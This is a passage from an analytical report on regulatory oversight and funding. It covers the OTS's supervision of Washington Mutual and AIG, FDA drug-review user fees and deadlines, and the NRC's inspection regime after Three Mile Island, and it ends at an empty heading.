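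The FDIC asked for access every year from 2005 to 2008. In 2005 the OTS denied it access to the subprime lender owned by WaMu's parent company. In 2006 the OTS refused all access for two months, then relented. In 2007 it let FDIC examiners in but would not let them read home loan files, the best evidence of how carelessly WaMu was lending. Senator Carl Levin, who led the Senate inquiry, remarked that the OTS seemed to act firmly only when another agency entered its jurisdiction.

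Insurance premiums gave the FDIC no leverage either. They depended on the OTS's rating and on WaMu's capital, so the FDIC's growing concern had no effect on them. WaMu paid nothing from 2003 to 2006, when the law barred charges on the best-rated banks because the insurance fund was large enough. It then owed $216 million through June 2008 but paid $51 million, because Congress had granted older contributors to the fund a credit.

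By the summer of 2008 the FDIC thought WaMu needed another $5 billion of capital and should be rated 4. The OTS disagreed and questioned the FDIC's model. The FDIC could have taken enforcement action itself, but normally it first had to make a written recommendation and give the OTS 60 days to act. It would then have needed approval from its own board, which included the director of the OTS. FDIC officials decided that persuasion would be easier. The OTS lowered the rating to 4 on 18 September, a week before WaMu failed.

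### AIG

The OTS also supervised the parent company of American International Group (AIG), a huge insurer, because AIG owned a savings bank. AIG's Financial Products unit, run largely from London, had sold credit default swaps, which were contracts to cover losses on other firms' securities. Many of those securities depended on American mortgages. When the securities lost value, the buyers of the swaps demanded cash collateral, and AIG ran out of cash. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury authorised $182.3 billion in aid, according to GAO's *Financial Crisis* (2011).

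Claims Journal's *AIG Had Early Warning from Government Regulators on Risk, Says House Chairman* (2008) quotes a letter of 10 March 2008 in which the OTS complained that AIG's oversight of the unit lacked "independence, transparency, and granularity". The criticism was sound, but AIG had stopped selling swaps on subprime securities about two years earlier, so the letter came too late to prevent the exposure.

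The OTS argued that its reach was limited because nobody regulated the market in credit derivatives, according to *US regulation*, a report on the trade site Risk.net. State insurance regulators had no power over the swaps. But the OTS could examine AIG's parent company, and its acting director, Scott Polakoff, later accepted some of the blame. Consumer Watchdog's *OTS admits fault in AIG oversight* reports that he admitted to senators that the agency had not fully assessed how AIG's complex instruments would respond to a downturn. The agency lacked the expertise to see the danger at AIG in time, whereas its examiners at WaMu understood the loans but did not act on what they knew. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that AIG's choice of a weak regulator had contributed to its failure, Insurance Journal reported.

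### The same bank under two examiners

It is hard to prove that one regulator is more lenient than another by comparing the banks they supervise, because a higher failure rate could mean either that the regulator is lenient or that reckless banks chose it. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by studying banks that could not choose their examiner.

The Riegle Act of 1994 led state and federal regulators to take turns examining most state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. Because the timetable did not depend on a bank's health, the rotation is a natural experiment. If federal examiners consistently gave the same bank a worse rating than state examiners did, the difference had to come from the examiners, since banks do not weaken and recover on a fixed schedule.

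The study covered 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, so a typical bank's rating worsened a little at a federal examination and partly recovered at the next state one. The average gap between federal and state ratings was about a third of the normal variation in a single bank's rating over time. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned less, but did not lend more slowly.

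The researchers found that banks with an unusually large gap between their federal and state ratings were more likely to get into serious trouble later, which suggests that the tougher ratings were not simply too harsh. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap was associated with a 40% higher chance of such trouble. This correlation may have other causes. The 2013 draft said that inconsistency makes regulation less effective, but the abstract of the published version, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), says only that it "may" do so.

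Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the size of a state's budget relative to the assets it supervised was clearly linked to how lenient the state was. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, gave ratings closer to the federal ones. The local economy had the strongest influence. When unemployment rose and banks were more likely to be in trouble, state examiners became more lenient relative to federal ones, presumably because they worried about local jobs and credit.

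The evidence on capture is less clear. An earlier draft (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) listed capture by the industry as a partial explanation. The 2013 version found no support for corruption or for "revolving doors", the idea that examiners go easy on banks that may later hire them. States whose examiners more often moved to financial firms were stricter, perhaps because they had better examiners. State regulators were more lenient towards larger banks, which pay them higher fees, but larger banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, which could explain the leniency too.

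### Fees or optimism

The case that fees captured the OTS rests mostly on how it treated WaMu. In a May 2007 email quoted by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the agency's director, John Reich, called Killinger "my largest constituent", a term better suited to a politician than a regulator. The OTS let WaMu write its own resolution and remove the review of its board, while it defended its authority against the FDIC. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011) summarises the Senate findings as a case of regulatory capture.

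Yet the OTS was just as slow to downgrade IndyMac, a California thrift about a tenth of WaMu's size that must have paid only a fraction of the fees WaMu did. IndyMac also kept a rating of 2 until shortly before it failed in July 2008. The inspectors general reported WaMu's share of the agency's income but did not attribute the agency's leniency to that income.

The FDIC's behaviour is even harder to explain by fees. It earned nothing from examining WaMu and would have paid for a failure, but it agreed with the rating of 2 until 2008. Its examiners saw the risks and justified the rating as the OTS did, by saying that the loans were performing. They added that nobody could have predicted how far house prices would fall. Reich had expressed similar confidence in 2005, saying that thrifts had the "know-how to manage these products through all kinds of economic cycles".

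Optimism is therefore probably the better explanation for the ratings up to 2006. It is a weaker explanation for the agency's failure to enforce its own demands, because checking borrowers' incomes is sensible whatever house prices do. It cannot explain the agency's delay in 2008, when prices were falling and WaMu was losing billions. Fear of starting a run may account for some of that delay, since news of harsh action could have frightened depositors. William Isaac, a former FDIC chairman, pointed out that the OTS wanted to keep WaMu in business, while the FDIC wanted to resolve its problems before the bank lost more value. But WaMu was also the OTS's largest source of income, and wanting to protect that income may have led the agency to overestimate the benefits of waiting.

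Separating the fees from the choice of regulator would have weakened that incentive without requiring more examiners. WaMu's fees would have mattered much less to the OTS if the bank could not have taken them to another regulator.

### The end of the OTS

The OTS had few defenders after the crises at WaMu, IndyMac, Countrywide and AIG. When the inspectors general and the Senate subcommittee published their findings in April 2010, Congress was already considering a bill to abolish the OTS, as the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu* noted. The Dodd-Frank Act, signed that July, abolished the agency. In July 2011 the OCC took over federal thrifts, the FDIC took over state-chartered ones, and the Federal Reserve took over their parent companies. The OTS closed three months later.

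Regulators still compete for banks after the abolition of the Office of Thrift Supervision. The OCC is still funded by fees from the banks it supervises, and those banks can still switch to a state charter. Agarwal and colleagues found that state banking departments often advertised their "accessibility" as a reason to choose them.

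## Drug review at the FDA and the industry fees that pay for it

Like the Office of Thrift Supervision, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets much of its money from the companies it oversees. In the early 1990s the FDA usually took more than two years to approve a new drug. Since 1992 it has charged drug companies fees and promised them decisions by fixed dates. Its drug-review staff has roughly quadrupled, and the agency now takes about a year to approve a standard application.

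### The backlog before 1992

Until 1962, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960 an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Kelsey kept it off the American market by repeatedly telling the manufacturer that its evidence was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval.

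From then on, a shortage of reviewers delayed drugs instead of letting them onto the market by default. The law gave the FDA 180 days to review each application, but reviews routinely took much longer, averaging 33 months in 1991, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. FDA officials also had reason to be slow. If they approved a harmful drug, they could expect a congressional hearing, but usually nobody could identify the patients who had died waiting for a good one. AIDS changed this, and in October 1988 more than a thousand activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs.

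The Reagan administration had proposed charging drug companies for reviews, but the industry objected. It feared that Congress would cut the FDA's budget by the amount the fees raised, and that companies would end up paying for the same slow service.

### The 1992 agreement

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of October 1992 met this objection. It charged companies for each application, each factory and each product on sale, and let the FDA spend the money only on drug review. In return, the FDA promised that by 1997 it would decide on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of urgent ("priority") ones within six. It could still reject any application. The fees expire every five years, so the FDA and the industry negotiate new targets each time. Congress has renewed the law six times, most recently in 2022, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page.

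Companies had good reason to accept the fees. The application fee has risen from $100,000 to $4.6 million, but a drug expected to sell $500 million a year would bring in that much in less than four days.

Under the current rule, the FDA may collect fees only if it also spends at least as much public money on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* puts that minimum at $288 million for the financial year that ended in September 2025, when the FDA spent $399 million of public money. The rule stops Congress from replacing public money with fees, but it does not make Congress share the cost of growth. From financial year 2021 to 2025, public spending on drug review rose by 2% and spending from fees rose by 23%.

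| | Early 1990s | Financial year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff-years spent on drug review | About 1,300 (1992) | 5,153 |
| Fee income | None before the law | $1.46 billion |
| Share of drug-review spending paid by fees | None before the law | 77% |
| Median time to approval, standard applications | About 27 months (1993) | 12 months |
| Median time to approval, priority applications | – | 8 months |

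A 2002 GAO review found that the median approval time fell from 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. 1993 is a fair starting point because most of the drugs approved that year were submitted before the user-fee law could have much effect.

Reviews probably became faster mostly because the FDA had more staff. In 2003 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues studied drugs submitted since the 1970s and found that reviews became shorter as the FDA's drug centre gained staff, whether fees or taxes paid for the staff. Congress could therefore have achieved much the same result with tax money, but for decades it had not.

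The fees also distorted the agency's work, because they paid for faster reviews but not for its other duties. The GAO found that staffing for those duties shrank during the 1990s. Until 2002 the FDA could not use fee money to monitor the safety of drugs already on sale, and Congress lifted the remaining limits only in 2007.

### How the fees follow the workload

The FDA sets the total it needs to raise, then divides it among the companies. For the financial year 2027, a company pays $4,600,753 for an application that includes clinical data, half that for one without, and $416,857 a year for each approved product, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The annual product fees supply 80% of the money, which keeps the FDA's income steady when the number of applications fluctuates. Fee-paying applications fell by 43% between 2021 and 2022, and an agency that relied on application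 fees would have had to lay off reviewers it later needed again.

Since 2003 the total has also included an adjustment for workload. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) sets out the current method in four steps. The FDA forecasts how many submissions of each kind it will receive, then uses employees' timesheets to convert the forecast into the number of staff needed. Its managers judge how many of those people it could hire and use. Finally, it converts that number into dollars and adds the amount to the fees.

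For 2026 the FDA forecast that its main drug centre would receive 127 new applications, up from 115 in 2024, and oversee 10,758 active programmes of human trials, up from 10,015. It expected slightly fewer meetings with companies. The workload adjustment was still zero, because the FDA thought its existing fee income would cover any staff it managed to hire. The adjustment had been $23.9 million for 2024 and $1.5 million for 2025.

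Managers' judgement has mattered more than the forecasts. Citeline's *US FDA User Fee Staffing* reports that by late 2022 the FDA had overruled its formula every time except once, and that it considered the formula's staffing levels largely unattainable. The fees had solved the FDA's shortage of money, but it still couldn't recruit enough people on government terms.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

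The 1997 renewal cut the target for standard reviews to 10 months and left the target for priority reviews at six. For novel drugs, the clock now starts after a 60-day initial check, so decisions are due 12 months after submission for standard reviews and eight months for priority reviews. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* estimates that year's median approval times at 12.0 and 8.0 months, so many reviews evidently end at the deadline.

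In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn asked whether review deadlines made approvals less safe. Using approval times going back to 1950, they found that approvals began to bunch in the last weeks before a deadline only after the 1992 law. They then compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time. For the drugs approved just before a deadline, the odds of a later safety withdrawal by the company were 5.5 times as high, and the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. The samples were small, so the margins of error were wide, and the true ratio for withdrawals could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 28.

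Three FDA officials replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and disputed that the link remained once these were corrected. Carpenter admitted the mistakes but said that the FDA's own records contained errors too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports that, in the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved just before a deadline between 1993 and 2005 (about 13 drugs) later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of the 226 others (about 11). A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but reclassifying three or four drugs would change it considerably.

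The deadline may not have caused the problems. Reviewers probably decide on clearly safe drugs early, so the drugs left near the deadline would include more doubtful ones. But the comparison group also included drugs whose reviews had run past the deadline, and these should have been among the most doubtful.

Several studies found that faster review generally did little harm. The GAO calculated that companies withdrew for safety reasons just over 3% of the new drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and about 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access under the fee law had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even when they blamed the law for every later safety withdrawal, they estimated a loss of at most 56,000 years. But the economist Mary Olson, also in 2008, found that drugs with shorter reviews led to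 more reports of serious side effects.

A 2017 study by Downing and colleagues in *JAMA* helps reconcile these findings. It followed 222 novel drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and counted withdrawals, new black-box warnings and other safety alerts. Drugs approved close to a deadline had these events at nearly twice the rate of other drugs, while those reviewed in under 200 days had them at less than half the rate of the rest. Fast review does not seem dangerous when the evidence is clear. The risk is greater when the deadline arrives while reviewers still have doubts. The FDA could reduce that risk by allowing a short extension in those cases, without slowing other reviews.

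### Fees and the charge of capture

When the law passed, critics said it made the FDA too dependent on drug companies for funds (*Prescription for Error?*, Harvard Magazine, 2008). Fees now pay 77% of the cost of drug review, so that criticism has become easier to make.

The way the FDA collects fees weakens the accusation that they bias its reviews. A company pays the application fee when it applies, whatever the outcome. The FDA pools the fees and fixes the total in advance, so approving one more drug mainly reduces what other companies pay. No single company contributes enough to threaten the agency the way Washington Mutual could threaten the Office of Thrift Supervision.

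The FDA also refuses applications fairly often. Janet Woodcock, a senior official, responded to the 2008 study by saying that the agency would not approve a drug that was not ready, KFF Health News reported. Approval rates give her claim some support. In the first round of review, the FDA approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard applications filed in the 2024 financial year, compared with 50% of standard applications filed in 2020. Most refusals are not final, because a company can supply more evidence and resubmit, but the delay can easily cost it a year of sales.

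The evidence of undue closeness is better in individual cases. In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, although none of the 11 outside advisers on its panel had accepted the key trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. A congressional inquiry later found that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with the company and called the process "rife with irregularities". Fees may have contributed, because the targets the industry negotiates include thousands of meetings a year between reviewers and companies. But patient groups had also campaigned hard for the drug, and they would have done so even if taxes had paid for the review.

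The industry's influence is easier to see in the agency's priorities. Every five years, companies can negotiate how quickly the FDA answers their letters, but no one with similar power pushes for closer monitoring of drugs already on sale.

### Why approval before sale matters

The fee system works largely because a drug company cannot sell its product until the FDA approves it. If reviewers are overworked, the company loses sales while its patent runs down, so it has a strong interest in paying for more reviewers. A bank has less reason to pay for more examiners, because it can keep lending when they are overworked and may even prefer them that way.

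Requiring approval before sale also gives the FDA information. A company must notify the FDA before testing a new drug on people, and the FDA can stop the trial. The company runs the trials at its own expense and hands over the results, usually including data on individual patients, which FDA statisticians can reanalyse. By the time the company applies for approval, the FDA may have been following the drug for years.

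When FDA reviewers have a question, a slow answer hurts the company more than the reviewers. A company awaiting approval for a drug that would sell $500 million a year would lose about $167 million in sales by taking four months to reply. Bear Stearns took that long to tell the SEC how much it had invested in subprime mortgages, and it kept trading throughout.

The FAA had similar power over the 737 MAX and still missed the danger of MCAS, so the right to withhold approval is not enough. The FAA had delegated most of the findings to Boeing's employees, whereas the FDA's own staff examine the trial data. The FDA is also better placed to learn of later changes, because drug makers have to report changes in how they make an approved drug and get approval for the larger changes. The drug centre handled 2,463 of these manufacturing submissions in the financial year 2024.

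Much of this bargaining power disappears once a drug is on sale. In 2000 a large trial linked the painkiller Vioxx to heart attacks. The FDA could not order label changes at the time, so it had to negotiate with the manufacturer, Merck, and the label did not carry the new information until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004. Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes and further studies in 2007, but *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found hundreds of required studies behind schedule. The FDA can fine a company for these delays or take its product off the market, but a fine may be small compared with the product's sales, and a withdrawal would also harm patients who rely on the drug.

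The FDA's power to keep a drug off the market until the agency approves it makes patients wait as well as the company. This power suits drugs better than products whose makers change them every few weeks, which is a problem for any plan to copy the system, including its fees, for AI companies.

### The staff losses of 2025

In the spring of 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA. It said the cuts would spare drug reviewers, but many reviewers left anyway. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, which relays an analysis by Endpoints News, reports that the main drug centre lost 746 people in the last quarter of the financial year and gained six. The smaller centre for vaccines and other biological products lost 194 and gained four. These losses exceeded the staff growth of the previous two years.

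The official figure for drug-review staff still rose that year, from 5,001 staff-years to 5,153, and payroll paid from fees rose by 6%. The figure counts paid hours over the year, including paid leave, so it largely misses departures near the end of the year and includes staff the agency had sent home on full pay. Anyone judging the FDA's capacity by this figure would have thought it was growing. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that industry negotiators asked in February 2026 why payroll had gone up after the cuts.

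Reviews of the most important drugs hardly slowed. Of the 53 novel drugs that the FDA approved in 2025, only two took more than 12 months after the FDA accepted the application, and in both cases the company had submitted new data. Less prominent reviews slowed more. Analysts at RBC Capital Markets, who also counted new uses and other changes to existing drugs, found that the FDA completed 78% of approvals on time in the second half of 2025, down from the usual 85% to 90%. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* reports that the share of applications the FDA approved fell to 73% in the third quarter, from an average of about 87%. By its preliminary count, the FDA was meeting eight of its ten review targets for applications received that year, after meeting all ten for the year before.

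The FDA seems to have protected the work with the most visible deadlines. Deadlines give managers a good reason to do this, but they also make it hard to see when reviews get worse, because a hurried review still counts as on time. Safety problems from such reviews might not appear for several years.

The agency had not recovered by late 2026. In November it had more than 1,000 open jobs, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported the same month that the FDA had quietly shelved a pilot scheme that promised selected companies even faster reviews. On 1 December the agency was again under an acting commissioner. Some analysts expect it to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting'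 commissioner* (Gardner, 2026).

The FDA kept collecting fees but could not use them to add reviewers. The FDA's *Public Meeting on Financial Transparency and Efficiency* (2026) forecast that payroll would fall by 6% in financial year 2026 while unspent fees grew from $414 million to $601 million. The agency did not expect to make any workload adjustment until it had restaffed its review offices. User fees can pay for staff that a legislature will not fund, but they cannot stop a government from dismissing those staff.

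### The renewal due in 2027

The current fee law expires at the end of September 2027. The industry and the FDA needed 127 negotiating sessions to agree on terms for the next five years, according to Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*. Patient and consumer groups had seven consultation meetings. The last took half an hour and confirmed that the negotiations were over, according to minutes from FDA (2026). At an earlier meeting, consumer groups raised concerns about transparency and asked for independent researchers to have access to data.

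The FDA published the proposed terms in August 2026. They include a discretionary one-time extension of a review deadline, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). If reviewers can use it when they still have doubts about a drug, it could relieve the pressure that Carpenter identified. According to another law firm's summary (Brossi, Werner and Klock, 2026), the FDA would also disclose more about its staffing capacity and finances, which would make a mismatch like the one in 2025 easier to spot.

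The companies won a concession on where they run trials. The FDA had wanted to charge an extra $10 million when a company first tested a drug on people overseas. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reports that negotiators replaced this with a $2 million discount for companies that run those first tests in the United States. Hobbs's *Watchdog Wednesday* (2026) reports that the agreement is also the first in 30 years to be shorter and cheaper than the one before and to plan for fewer new jobs. Planning for fewer jobs is realistic while the FDA has a thousand vacancies, but it could leave the agency short of staff again if applications keep rising through 2032.

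The FDA must send Congress its final recommendations for renewing the fee law by 15 January 2027, as Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* notes. Fees pay for more than three-quarters of drug review, so Congress cannot safely let the law lapse, which gives the industry considerable influence over the law's contents. President Biden signed the last renewal on 30 September 2022, the day the old law expired. The FDA would have a larger cushion this time. It estimates that it will hold $688 million in usable fees when the current law expires, enough for about 24 weeks of spending, largely because it has not replaced the staff it lost.

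## Nuclear inspection after Three Mile Island

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, fell behind its industry in the 1970s and then caught up. Like the FDA, it now gets most of its money from the companies it oversees. It also stations inspectors permanently at every nuclear plant, and the industry has run its own inspection body since 1979. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell by about 90% between 1985 and 2007. Companies had almost stopped ordering new reactors, which helped the NRC catch up.

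### What the NRC missed in the 1970s

The United States had about 20 power reactors in 1970 and 68 in 1980. New reactors grew from about 200 megawatts around 1960 to more than 1,000 by the mid-1970s, so quickly that utilities ordered big reactors before anyone had run one for long. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974 to take over safety regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had also promoted nuclear power.

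On 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Because of a misleading gauge, the operators thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. They did not realise for more than two hours that the reactor was losing coolant, and about half the core melted. The accident caused no deaths or injuries.

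President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The commission found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had neglected overall safety. The agency collected a great deal of information about operating reactors but had no systematic way to look for danger signs in it. Shortly before the accident, the reactor's main inspector had completed an inspection by reading the utility's records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment.

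The NRC had also left important components out of its reviews. It focused on equipment labelled "safety-related", and the utility proposed the labels. The relief valve did not qualify because a second valve behind it could block a leak, and the second valve did not qualify because the relief valve stood in front of it.

The NRC had a clear warning. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency pumps. In its published account, the NRC called this a valve malfunction and did not mention what the operators had done. In 1978 one of its inspectors raised the operators' mistake but made no progress for about five months. He took it to two of the agency's commissioners a week before the accident at Three Mile Island.

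More staff would have helped the NRC inspect equipment, but an employee had found the problem before the accident and his superiors had not acted. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the NRC could not ensure acceptable safety "with its present organization, staff, and attitudes".

### Inspectors at every plant

The Atomic Energy Commission tried placing inspectors at plants in 1974, and the NRC adopted the idea in 1977. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* reports that 20 resident inspectors were working in 1978. The accident sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating site had at least one resident inspector.

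A site with one or two reactors now normally has two resident inspectors, and a site with three reactors has three. They walk through the plant, watch tests and repairs, and respond to emergencies. Federal rules give them free office space and the same access as plant employees, and bar the company from announcing their arrival. The FAA's inspectors at Boeing, by contrast, usually announced their visits. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices carry out the more technical inspections.

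Inspectors who work beside the same people every day may become too friendly with them. NRC (2022) explains that a resident inspector can stay at one plant for no more than seven years, must disclose any earlier relationship with its staff or contractors, and should avoid social events that plant employees attend. But rotation also replaces inspectors who know a plant well with newcomers who have to learn it. NRC (1997), a paper on this trade-off, reported that resident inspectors had become less experienced on average and that more had left the programme in each of the previous four years.

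The programme needs little more than 100 people to cover the country's roughly 54 sites. Even so, seven resident offices fell below 90% of their planned staffing in 2025, according to the NRC.

### The industry inspects itself

In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its starting budget was $11 million a year, according to Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*. By 2010 it had a budget of $99 million and about 400 employees, including some 60 on loan from utilities. It paid industry salaries, so it avoided the difficulty government agencies have in hiring experts.

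INPO inspected each site every two years, sending a team of about 20 for two weeks. About a third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were experts from the industry. None of these experts could come from the utility under inspection, which made them more independent than Boeing's unit members, who checked their own employer's aircraft.

The utilities had a strong reason to cooperate, because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and Congress against all of them. One utility chief executive told his peers that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's book on the nuclear industry's self-regulation, takes its title from this idea and describes that self-regulation as a surprising success.

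INPO grades plants from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president shows the grades to the utilities' chief executives in a closed room. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes an executive from Rees's book who called this management by embarrassment. The executive said that those with the best grades "puff up" and those with the worst have to discuss their problems in front of everyone.

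The utilities' mutual insurer also sees the ratings and charges higher-rated plants lower premiums. It requires plant owners to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight.

INPO still needed the government's backing. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, but the company resisted for more than two years and was able to ignore INPO's letters. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. An INPO panel then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. Taylor and Wolak credit the panel with breaking the stalemate, but by then the plant was closed and Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's permission to reopen it.

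INPO keeps its reports secret. At first it sent them to the whole industry, and Rees found that their writers were softening their criticism to avoid embarrassing the utilities. It later sent each report only to the plant's owner, and INPO's chief executive said this made discussions more candid. INPO tells the NRC about serious problems, but the public cannot judge how strict INPO is.

This arrangement also tempted the NRC to do less. *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) describes how the industry resisted government inspection of plant management and the NRC deferred to INPO's programmes instead in the mid-1980s. INPO also wrote to the NRC to object to what it considered inappropriate use of performance figures to compare plants and put pressure on them.

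### Fees for inspection as well as licensing

Congress began to shift the NRC's costs onto the industry in the 1980s, and a 1990 law required fees to cover almost the whole budget. In 2025 they covered about 85%. Companies pay by the hour for reviews of their applications, plus about $5 million a year for each operating reactor. The annual fees support work such as inspection and research. The FDA's fees, by contrast, at first paid only for drug review.

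A reactor owner cannot take its fees to another regulator, as Washington Mutual could. But when reactors close, the remaining owners have to pay more unless the NRC cuts its spending, which gives the industry a reason to press for a smaller agency. Around 2012 the NRC had about 4,000 employees and a budget of $1 billion, according to Taylor and Wolak. By 2024 it had fewer than 3,000 employees, although the number of reactors had fallen only from 104 to 94. Part of the staff decline was reasonable, because the agency had hired people to license new reactors, most of which were never built.

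The fees cannot explain the first improvements in safety, because they did not cover most of the budget until 1991. They mainly protected the larger agency that Congress had already built.

### Why the plants became safer

The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports that automatic emergency shutdowns, known as scrams, fell from more than 500 in 1985 to about 50 in 2007, or from more than five per reactor to about one for every two reactors. Over the same period, events with serious safety implications fell from almost 2.5 per reactor to 0.1.

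Plants might have improved anyway, because every unplanned shutdown costs the owner revenue. Taylor and Wolak list other possible causes, such as mergers that gave plants to more experienced operators, state pricing schemes that rewarded reliability, and competitive electricity markets. But most of the mergers and markets came too late to explain the early gains. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Performance* (1998), an industry account, reports that scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns) fell from 7.3 per plant for every 7,000 hours of operation in 1980 to almost none in 1997.

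Operators also learned from experience, but a 1996 study that Taylor and Wolak cite found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell faster after Three Mile Island than before. The risk fell most at the plants that had been least reliable, as one would expect if inspectors and other utilities were pressing the worst performers to improve. INPO's contribution is much harder to separate from the NRC's, because both expanded at the same time. The NRC credits both organizations.

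### What stricter oversight cost

The Nuclear Energy Institute says the improvements of the 1980s required more staff and raised operating costs, which later fell from 1.76 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1990 to 1.36 cents in 1996, adjusted for inflation.

Construction was a bigger problem. Many plants that were unfinished in 1979 took years longer than planned and cost far more, partly because the NRC changed its requirements during construction. To the extent that this led utilities to burn more coal, the extra air pollution probably killed many more people than Three Mile Island did. The Cato Institute, which favours free markets, complained in 1987 that the NRC relied mainly on detailed instructions instead of setting performance standards and checking the results.

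These objections have merit, but stricter rules did not cause the collapse in reactor orders. Orders had nearly stopped before the accident because electricity demand was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive, and utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Some of the later cost also came from the NRC's earlier haste. The Kemeny Commission noted that companies could start building before their designs were complete, so the full safety review came after they had spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

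### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where operators had made the same mistake in 1977, found a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acidic cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the coolant. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had a serious loss-of-coolant accident.

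Resident inspectors had worked at the plant throughout. They could not easily see the top of the reactor while it was running, but rust had been clogging filters inside the building. NRC staff knew of some of these signs, but nobody connected them to corrosion of the reactor's lid. INPO's teams missed the corrosion too. The NRC had given the plant only green performance ratings, the best on a scale that runs from green to red.

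The NRC also could have found the hole sooner. In August 2001, worried about cracked nozzles at similar plants, it asked owners to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, but the agency let the plant run until February 2002 after its owner, FirstEnergy, gave assurances that proved false. FirstEnergy paid $28 million in 2006 to avoid prosecution for misleading the NRC.

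On-site inspectors therefore need specialists who can interpret their reports and managers willing to act on them. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Demographics* shows that the agency expanded its yearly check on resident inspectors' experience partly in response to the review of Davis-Besse. Still, that one near miss in a fleet of about 100 reactors is weak evidence against resident inspectors, since they may have prevented others that nobody counted.

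### An industry that stopped growing

The NRC had time to catch up because its workload stopped growing quickly. The number of reactors rose to 105 by 1998, but utilities had ordered the new ones years before. They finished one reactor in 1996 and did not finish another for 20 years. If the fleet had kept growing at the rate of the 1970s, the NRC would have had to inspect about 230 reactors by 1990, roughly twice the actual number. Designs also changed slowly, so what an inspector learned in 1985 was still useful in 1995.

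Resident inspectors and INPO might still have worked in a growing industry, but the NRC would have had to train inspectors much faster. It would also have been under more pressure to put licensing first, as it had done before 1979.

### Fewer inspections and more applications

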